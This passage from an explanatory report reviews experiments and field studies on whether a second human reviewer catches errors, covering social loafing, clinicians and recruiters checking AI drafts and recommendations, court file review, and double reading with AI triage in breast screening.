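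The 60 participants in the blinded experiment showed no social loafing. People working alone found an average of 3.58 of every nine targets, and pairs found 6.38. Pairs also raised more false alarms, with 3.00 per pair over the whole session compared with 1.60 per person working alone.

In the other experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks from a supposed partner. The computer had scripted these marks to be perfect for the first three quarters and to miss all nine targets in the last quarter. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the first inspectors (8.9 seconds) but close to people working alone (7.6 seconds). In the last quarter they found 3.05 of the nine targets, while people working alone found 3.21. The loafing that had been marked in 2022 was now too small to detect. Pairs found 6.06 targets, again doing much better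 than one person.

Cymek suspects that competing tasks explain the different results, because a busy person has more reason to leave the shared job to a partner. That is plausible but unproven, since the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the earlier partner only flagged a product as faulty, while the later one marked the exact spot. If she is right, the less favourable result applies to most offices, where reviewers have competing tasks, like the adviser's forty other letters.

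The blinded experiment also provides evidence on whether two inspectors tend to miss the same targets. First inspectors found 4.47 of nine targets and second inspectors 4.10. If they had missed targets independently, a pair would have found about 6.5, which is very close to the actual 6.38. But chance plays a large part in this task, because the targets are small and randomly placed, and a tired inspector may miss any of them. Two people who start from the same faulty summary will probably miss more of the same errors, so Cymek's pairs may have gained more from the second person than the warehouse would.

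Pairs also used about twice as much time per image as one person, 15.3 seconds compared with 8.0. Cymek did not test one person with twice the time, so the experiment does not show whether the company would do better to give a single reviewer an hour.

### Checking after a robot

In dual approval of AI-assisted content, even the first reviewer is checking a machine's work. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Some worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected, with the defects marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter.

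People who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Yet the two groups had uncovered about the same area of the boards and spent about the same time on them up to that point, and they reported similar effort. The researchers suggest that the robot's partners kept searching the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on five defects, and the difference would narrowly have missed significance in a two-sided test.

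If the effect is real, employers will find this kind of loafing hard to detect. The warehouse company could log how long the adviser keeps the folder open and which pages she views, but the log would look the same whether or not she thought about them. The Berlin click counts may have the same weakness. A person can click on both readings without comparing them with the diagnosis, so the counts could understate how much people slacken.

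### Nurses, train controllers and proofreaders

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) tested professionals too, in a randomised simulation where 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines in scenarios with deliberate errors. Each pair worked both ways, with one nurse checking alone and with two checking separately. Single checks caught 66.3% of errors and double checks caught 77.7%. If two nurses had each missed errors at the single-check rate, independently of each other, they would have caught about 89%. The second nurse therefore added about half the gain expected from independent checks. The proportion was similar in Berlin in 2016, though this is probably a coincidence.

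That average combines very different results for experienced and junior nurses. Experienced nurses went from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were independent. Nurses with less than five years' experience went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance. These junior nurses also detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. This differs from the Berlin pattern, in which first checkers kept up their effort. One possible reason is that a junior nurse expects a colleague to know better, whereas the Berlin participants were strangers with equally little training. Double-checking also took almost five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

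*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) reports a similar overall result from an earlier simulation, in which two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many.

An employer that uses two checkers also has to decide whether they should work together. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 participants look for misrouted trains in pairs. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who collaborated. Participants also did better when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse them. Checking a dismissal letter may be similar, since comparing a date with the folder is easier than judging whether hospital treatment excuses a late arrival.

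The evidence for having two people work together comes from proofreading. In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) planted 20 errors in two Japanese texts. Sixteen students read the texts alone, and sixteen pairs each shared a booklet and discussed what they found. The pairs found an average of 9.94 errors, compared with 6.31 for the individuals. Nihei and colleagues think discussion helped people notice kinds of error they had not been looking for.

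Nearly all of that gain was in surface errors, such as missing or swapped letters. The other ten errors changed the meaning, for example by turning "went" into "did not go", and readers could catch them only by following the meaning of the text. Pairs found an average of 4.38 of these errors and individuals found 3.88, a difference that was not significant. Two people reading separately would have found about 6.2 between them, assuming that each found errors at the individual rate and missed them independently. The pairs took 50% longer than the individuals, so they used three times as much labour. A wrong count of warnings is an error of meaning, and on this evidence the manager and the adviser would not find it much more often by checking together than either would alone.

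Reading aloud may not help either. Nihei and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Riefer in which one person read a text aloud to a partner who followed silently. These pairs caught no more errors than two people reading separately. But both partners had the same text in front of them, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from having one person read the letter while the other searches the folder.

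### Why the results differ

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and concluded that two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Pairs did better in several of the experiments above, so this conclusion is too pessimistic about double-checking in general. The results vary with how the pair worked and who had a reason to make less effort.

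| Experiment | How the pair worked | Competing tasks | Who slackened | Did the pair beat one person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, pairs | Together, one set of controls | Yes | Not measured | No |
| Cymek and colleagues | At the same time | Yes | Both | Slightly, but not significantly |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, team result only | At the same time | Yes | Both | No |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, individual feedback expected | At the same time | Yes | Neither | Yes |
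| Cymek and Manzey, blinded | One after the other | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| Cymek and Manzey, verdicts visible | One after the other | Yes | Second checker | Yes |
| Cymek, blinded | One after the other | No | Neither | Yes |
| Cymek, marks visible | One after the other | No | Neither, compared with working alone | Yes |

People reduced their effort most when nobody could tell who had done the work. In the 2016 experiment, a participant could skip a check without her partner or the experimenters blaming her, and her partner might do the check anyway. Participants who expect individual feedback lose this anonymity. When two people check in sequence and the second sees the first's verdict, only the first loses it, and the second has a reason to think that her own effort will change nothing. Hiding the first verdict from the second checker removes that reason.

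The evidence for individual feedback is stronger than the evidence for blinding. Manzey and colleagues and Cymek each compared people with and without the prospect of feedback within a single study. In both 2022 and 2024, blinding varied only between separate experiments, so other differences between the sessions may have contributed to the results. In 2024, blinded pairs found about 70% of the last nine targets, compared with 67% for unblinded pairs. Blinding seems to help a busy second checker maintain her effort, but these experiments don't establish that it helps pairs catch many more errors overall.

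### What carries over to an office

None of these participants was reading an AI-drafted document. Most were students who had learned their task minutes earlier and would never see the consequences of a mistake. They could find the correct answer by glancing at a gauge or clicking on two readings, whereas the adviser had to suspect that an appeal decision might exist, find it in a folder and understand that it cancelled a warning. Using these experiments to predict how professionals will behave assumes that such differences matter little.

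Many of the pairs were also partly fictional. In Cymek's 2024 study, for example, participants wrongly believed their computers were connected, and she calculated the team results afterwards by combining individual scores. This design makes it easy to isolate the effect of believing that one has a partner, but it leaves out interactions between real colleagues, such as deferring to a senior manager or returning a careless letter with an irritated note.

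Because the researchers usually assigned people to conditions at random, it is reasonable to conclude that sharing the task caused people to check less and that expecting feedback restored their checking. The percentages are much less likely to hold in other settings. If a reviewer who normally misses 30% of errors found 25% fewer of them, his miss rate would rise to about 48%. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, two such reviewers would let more errors through than one careful reviewer working alone. But the 25% comes from people juggling three tasks in an imaginary chemical plant, so it isn't a good reason for a company to drop its second reviewer.

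Researchers disagree on whether loafing is better or worse in real workplaces than in the laboratory. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the scientists behind the robot experiment note that people in a laboratory know someone is watching them. The scientists expect a greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, which would describe many approval queues. Joachim Hüffmeier and colleagues take the opposite view in a 2022 article whose title states that group members in field settings often show effort gains instead of loafing. According to the University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen*, which lists the article, a central trigger for such gains is the feeling that others depend on one's contribution.

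Both could be right about different reviewers. An adviser who knows she is the only person who will read the health records has good reason to feel needed, but one who adds a second approval to letters a trusted manager has already approved is much more like the students who stopped clicking.

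## Experiments on people reviewing AI drafts and recommendations

Earlier experiments used simulators, but in recent years researchers have tested how well doctors, recruiters, law students and police supervisors check AI drafts and recommendations, nearly always one person at a time.

A review can fail in three ways, and the warehouse manager who approved the wrong count of warnings could have failed in any of them:

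- Not looking: he never opens the personnel folder.
- Looking without the means to check: he opens the folder, but nobody has filed the appeal decision there, or he doesn't realise that it cancels a warning.
- Seeing the error but deferring: he reads the decision, notices that it conflicts with the summary, and assumes the AI must have taken it into account.

The difference matters to a company that wants to add a second reviewer. She can catch an error the manager missed by not looking, as long as she looks herself. But if the appeal decision isn't in the folder, she will miss the error too, however careful she is. If the manager had a doubt and didn't mention it, she has to find the problem again herself.

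### Replies to patients

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in such drafts. Twenty primary care doctors from one hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, including wrong facts and harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether their edits removed the errors.

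On average, the 20 doctors missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor missed none. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

These ratings suggest that most of the doctors didn't notice the errors, since few people would call a draft trustworthy after finding a harmful omission in it. But the researchers measured edits, which can't show whether a doctor skimmed the reply or read it closely and still missed the errors. The study also had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so it can't show whether patients would have been safer without the AI.

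The harm from such misses depends on how often the drafts are wrong. In an earlier study, described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, radiation oncologists judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could risk death. If doctors missed two-thirds of the risky drafts, almost 5% of all drafts would reach patients with a dangerous mistake. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different messages and GPT-4 is now an old model.

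Doctors also use the drafts less in practice than in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots adopted few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. Editing doesn't guarantee safety, because a doctor can shorten a long-winded reply and leave the wrong dose in it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 patient conversations, highlights that editing also takes up time the AI was supposed to save.

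### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Doctors who have studied the weaknesses of AI can still follow its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the model's real recommendations, while the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three cases.

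Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group with the planted errors. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an estimated difference of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

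Those averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the other three, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 points, or 37 points on the adjusted estimate. The doctors would still have got more than half of them right.

The doctors had other sources and about twelve minutes per case, so most of them could probably have checked. Some may not have looked any further once the AI had offered a plausible diagnosis, while others may have had doubts but deferred to it. The trial also can't show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

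It had no group working without AI either, but other trials did. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper that proposes a benchmark for AI second opinions, summarises several of them. In one, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

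Doctors can also lose accuracy by distrusting good advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. In 477 of them (9.1%), a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. Another 4,327 were right both times, and the remaining 460 were wrong. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 cases, so in at least 340 cases the pathologist was wrong although the AI had shown the right diagnosis. A reviewer who treated every AI prediction with suspicion would have made these results worse.

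### Shortlists that favour one race

A biased candidate ranking is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online in the United States and asked them to choose candidates for 16 occupations, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally well qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Names and club memberships indicated that two of the four qualified candidates were white and that the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic.

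Participants made their first choice without AI. In the next three rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in a third.

Without AI, participants picked a mostly white shortlist for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants favoured white candidates about as often as it did.

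Participants who followed the recommendations were not necessarily careless. Nothing in the CVs contradicted the recommendations, and following them was a reasonable way to choose between equally good candidates. A participant who studied the CVs for an hour would still have found no error, because the bias shows only when someone compares many shortlists. A second recruiter with the same five CVs would not have found it either. A company could find this kind of bias by having someone count whom the tool recommends across a few hundred vacancies.

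Some participants weren't paying much attention. In 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds, so their main results cover only rounds where participants paid at least some attention.

Thinking that the AI's recommendations were of poor quality gave participants limited protection from their influence. When choosing for well-paid jobs, participants who thought this were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates if the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Experience of hiring and familiarity with AI in recruitment made no detectable difference. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. This appeared to increase their choice of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by up to 13%,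 but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate the AI biases that enter their own decisions. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because Wilson and colleagues did not ask participants to look for bias. They said only that they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time.

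### Professionals warned about discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did warn people. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

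About a third of the professionals decided without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed how each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

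The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

The professionals ignored much advice that would have earned them money, but the AI's small influence still changed whom they discriminated against. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they followed its bias and favoured men. The fair AI did not remove their preference for German applicants.

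These professionals could see the problem because the screen showed the effect of an applicant's gender, so the experiment is the best evidence here that reviewers can see an error and still defer to the AI. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The payments also encouraged deference, because the discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, and a professional who rejected its advice on principle could expect to earn less.

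EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes from the study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This raises a difficulty for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on overseers who understand the system's limits and can override it. The professionals in the study had a warning, an explanation and a free choice, but no clear instruction to put fairness before performance. A second reviewer from the same company would probably have the same priorities unless the company gave her different ones.

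### Court files

AI made reviewers faster and more accurate in an experiment on default judgments, which a court can issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who will check the claim for mistakes. They spend an average of four minutes on each case file, which is about 55 pages long. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

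Sixty-six law students then received 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Some students had only the file and a checklist of legal requirements. Others also had an AI assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement and highlighted the passages in the file that the verdict relied on. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

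The researchers' published detection rates also show how many real defects each group missed:

| Requirement | Defects | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
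| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 |

The miss rate fell from 25% to 16%, but most of the improvement came from a single requirement. Across the other four requirements, students missed 15 defects without AI and 13 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The assistant more clearly reduced false alarms, which fell by a little under half. Fewer false alarms matter to a court with a backlog, but finding the defects does more to protect a debtor facing an invalid claim.

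The assistant was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Students accepted some of its wrong verdicts that students without AI would have judged correctly, but they corrected most of its mistakes. The highlighted passages probably helped, because a student could compare a date with the line it came from without searching the whole file. The passages were less useful for checking ownership of the debt, which requires piecing together several documents.

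Worledge and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with either AI highlights of the original text or AI summaries. The highlights cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. A summary, which is all the warehouse manager had, neither saved time nor improved the work.

A much larger trial measured what judges produced with AI but not the errors they missed. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to get an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with a general course on technology and law, or the general course alone. In a district with typical exposure, introducing the assistant with training in its use raised the number of resolved cases by an estimated 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which is mildly reassuring. But people appeal only if they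 notice something wrong and can afford to act on it, so errors like those Worledge and colleagues found in Los Angeles might never affect the appeal rate.

### Police reports and legal filings

Police supervisors have to approve their officers' reports, so they are already second reviewers whenever an officer uses AI to write one. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, describes an experiment in which 92 senior American officers, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, assessed 80 reports. Officers had drafted 20 of these with Draft One, an AI product from the police equipment company Axon. The supervisors did no better than chance when asked which reports involved AI.

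A department therefore can't rely on supervisors to spot the AI drafts and read them more carefully, so it would have to label them. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy but approved them as often as the others. This looks like deference, although a lower rating doesn't mean that a supervisor had identified a particular false statement. The supervisors may also have thought the reports were less good but still good enough.

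There is even less evidence on lawyers checking AI-drafted filings. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that after more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, lawyers have instructions to review such filings carefully and independently. Yet existing research barely describes how often the tools fail at legal work, how serious the failures are, or how easily a reader can detect them. Without this information, a law firm can't estimate what a second reader would add.

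### What explanations, training, expertise and time changed

Explaining how an AI reached its answer doesn't reliably help people reject wrong answers. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another experiment, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

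Reviewers do better with something they can verify, such as the highlighted passages in the Los Angeles experiment. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors were better at judging when to trust an AI if they could follow its use of tools than if they saw only its reasoning. With the reasoning alone, they trusted 67 wrong outputs and distrusted 37 correct ones. For the warehouse, a link from "three live warnings" to the three warning letters would be more useful than a paragraph about how the AI had counted them, though it still wouldn't lead anyone to the health note.

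Training seems to affect how people use AI more clearly than how well they catch its errors. Judges in Pakistan who were trained on the specific assistant they had used it four times as much as those who took a general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify, and gave it more bounded tasks, such as improving text and summarising. Mehmood and colleagues consider these tasks better suited to language models. That is plausible for editing a judge's own prose, but less so for summaries, which can omit crucial material.

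Despite their expertise, the doctors answering patients had high miss rates and the European professionals did not correct a discriminatory AI. Neither study included novices, so expertise may still have helped. The Parliament Magazine article describes child welfare experts in the UK who did correct erroneous algorithmic advice. One possible reason is that a social worker may know things about a family that the algorithm doesn't, whereas the doctors had no such extra knowledge about an invented patient.

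None of the main experiments compared reviewers given more time with reviewers given less, so the effect of time pressure is partly guesswork. The Los Angeles study allows an indirect comparison. Law students working without AI rejected eight of the eleven cases they saw that had the most serious defects. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects of that kind. The students had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff average four. But the students also had an explicit checklist and no backlog, and they may have been looking harder for reasons to reject.

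### Two people reading the same AI draft

No published experiment appears to have counted the errors that two human reviewers miss, separately and together, in the same AI-written document, though a few studies come close.

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists used AI to turn news articles into short video scripts, and an editor later assessed the results. The AI had introduced four of the six major errors and five of the eight minor ones, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. One script included the phrase "training my own railings". When the editor saw the video and asked whether this was a real expression, the journalist, who had noticed the phrase but deferred to the AI, answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." This illustrates what a second reader can add, but the study was small, many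 of the errors were matters of style, and nobody counted the errors the editor missed.

The Los Angeles researchers had several law students check each court file separately, without AI, to establish the correct answers. For the five requirements in the table above, two students gave the same verdict in 88% to 97% of cases. Whenever they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong, so a court could find files to recheck by comparing two separate verdicts. The comparison would miss files on which both reviewers made the same mistake.

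AI can make agreement between reviewers less informative. Suppose two recruiters each favour the AI's preferred group 90% of the time, as participants did in the severe cases in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Even if they decide independently, both will favour that group on 81% of shortlists. This agreement mostly shows that both recruiters followed the same recommendation, but a manager might take it as evidence that the shortlists are sound.

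The doctors' results allow a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer would help. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty reply, and the average miss rate was 66.6%, so about 13 or 14 must have missed each one. If a clinic picked two of these doctors at random and had them check the same faulty draft separately, both would miss the error about 43% of the time. That is much lower than the 67% for one doctor, but still high for messages about someone's health.

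The second doctor would catch only about 35% of what the first had missed, the same figure as in the earlier calculation for two reviewers whose misses had a correlation of 0.5. Here, though, the misses of randomly paired doctors show almost no correlation, because the four faulty drafts were about equally hard. The second doctor catches little because she misses two-thirds of the errors herself. A shared AI draft can therefore weaken dual approval by making each reviewer more likely to miss an error, even if their misses are not correlated.

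Correlation between the two doctors' misses could raise the pair's miss rate further, to about 56% of the faulty drafts if the correlation were 0.5. Four planted errors are too few to show how much difficulty varies in practice, and two doctors who work in the same clinic and use the same tool every day may be more alike than two picked at random. The estimate also assumes that the second doctor sees the original draft and reads it as carefully as she would alone.

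Adding a third doctor would help a clinic with these miss rates, but helping the first two check better could do more. Three randomly chosen doctors would all miss the error about 27% of the time. If better access to the record or more time cut each doctor's miss rate to 40%, two doctors whose misses were independent would both miss it 16% of the time.

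## Field studies of double-checking at work

The best field evidence on second reviewers comes from breast screening and hospital medicines, where employers have long required two people to check the same thing. Most of these checks involved no AI, but trained staff did them while working through long queues in which nearly every item was fine, much as a human resources adviser does when approving AI-drafted letters.

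### Two readers for every mammogram

In most European breast screening programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, each examine a woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, the programme may recall her or send the case to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decides. American programmes normally use one reader.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled only 4.08%. They found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers than the first readers' decisions alone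 would have, and recalled about 5,400 fewer women. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, pooled earlier studies and also found that double reading with arbitration raised detection and lowered recalls.

Without arbitration, a second reader causes more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 Dutch screenings in which either reader could trigger a recall. The second readers found 82 cancers beyond the 616 that the first readers had flagged, an increase of 13%. They also recalled another 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

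Dual approval resembles the Dutch rule because either reviewer can stop a document. A company could add arbitration by sending disputed letters to its head of human resources, which need not take much time if disputes are rare. In England, readers disagreed on about 3.4% of mammograms.

These studies may overstate what a second reader adds. They had no group of radiologists who knew they were reading alone, and Coolen and colleagues warn that readers might behave differently without a colleague to catch their mistakes. If the first readers were loafing because someone else would check, the second readers were partly catching misses that double reading had caused. The extra cancers also tended to be less aggressive in both countries, and some might never have harmed the patient.

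Second readings are cheap, though. A Dutch screening cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that paid for the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the programme spent less than about €4,000 on second readings for each extra cancer they found, not counting the cost of false alarms. A radiologist can read perhaps 50 examinations an hour, but the adviser may need half an hour for one personnel folder.

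Both radiologists also look at the original image, whereas the warehouse manager relied on a summary.

### When the second reader can see the first verdict

English breast screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used this difference to study blinding in the records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second reader recalled 2.3% of women either way.

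The second readers therefore seem to have copied some alarms but not the all-clears. That is more encouraging for the warehouse company than the laboratory results, in which people checked less when they saw a reliable partner's verdicts. Perhaps the all-clears had little influence because readers clear about 95% of mammograms, so the second reader already expected one. A manager's approval of a letter may be just as routine. But English readers examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and an adviser with less practice may defer more.

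In cancer screening in England, blinding the second reader to the first reader's verdict made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. Blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% without blinding. Some of that difference probably reflects other differences between the centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier verdict to copy.

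A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, found that blinding had a larger effect in a programme without arbitration. Screening caught 83.1% of cancers with blinded second readers and 75.5% with unblinded ones. Blinding also raised recalls from 2.9% to 3.3% of women. Arbitration explains why blinding reduced recalls in England and increased them in the Netherlands, but not why only the Dutch readers found clearly more cancers with blinding.

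The English data also give a rough estimate of how often second readers miss the same cancers as first readers. In the blinded group, the first readers flagged 3,066 of the 3,355 cancers that screening found, so the second readers added 289. Another 724 women whom the centres did not recall developed cancer within three years. If all 724 cancers were visible on the mammograms and both readers missed them, the second readers caught 29% of the cancers the first readers had missed.

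But many of those cancers were probably not visible. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites studies in which only about 20% to 30% of such cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening. If a quarter of the 724 were visible, the second readers caught about 61% of what the first had missed. The two readers' misses would have a correlation of about 0.7 if all 724 were visible and 0.4 if a quarter were, so the value of 0.5 used in the earlier calculations is plausible for this task. The true overlap could be smaller, because arbitrators may have dismissed some cancers that one reader had flagged.

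In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 Scottish cases in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Pairs who agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, but the study had only 712 cancers across 81 pairs, so it could easily have missed an effect. The records also didn't show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

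### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading without AI or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If the system produced no score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

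The AI also helped the radiologists find cancers. They could see the risk score from the start, and after a first look at a higher-risk examination they turned on marks showing suspicious areas. In both groups, second readers could see the first reader's verdict.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main results:

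| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. But screening can find more cancers by picking up ones that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, are a better test of whether the single readers were missing dangerous tumours.

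The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim fairly narrowly. This is good evidence that the new procedure was not much worse than double reading by this measure, but not proof that it was better.

### Reserving the second reader for riskier cases

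An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 or so women in both groups, shows why the triage saved so much work:

| AI risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If second readers added the same share of cancers in every group as they did in England, they would find one extra cancer for about every 155 examinations with a score of 10, and one for every 10,500 with a lower score. The difference could be smaller if low-scoring cancers are harder to see, because first readers would miss more of them, leaving more for second readers to find.

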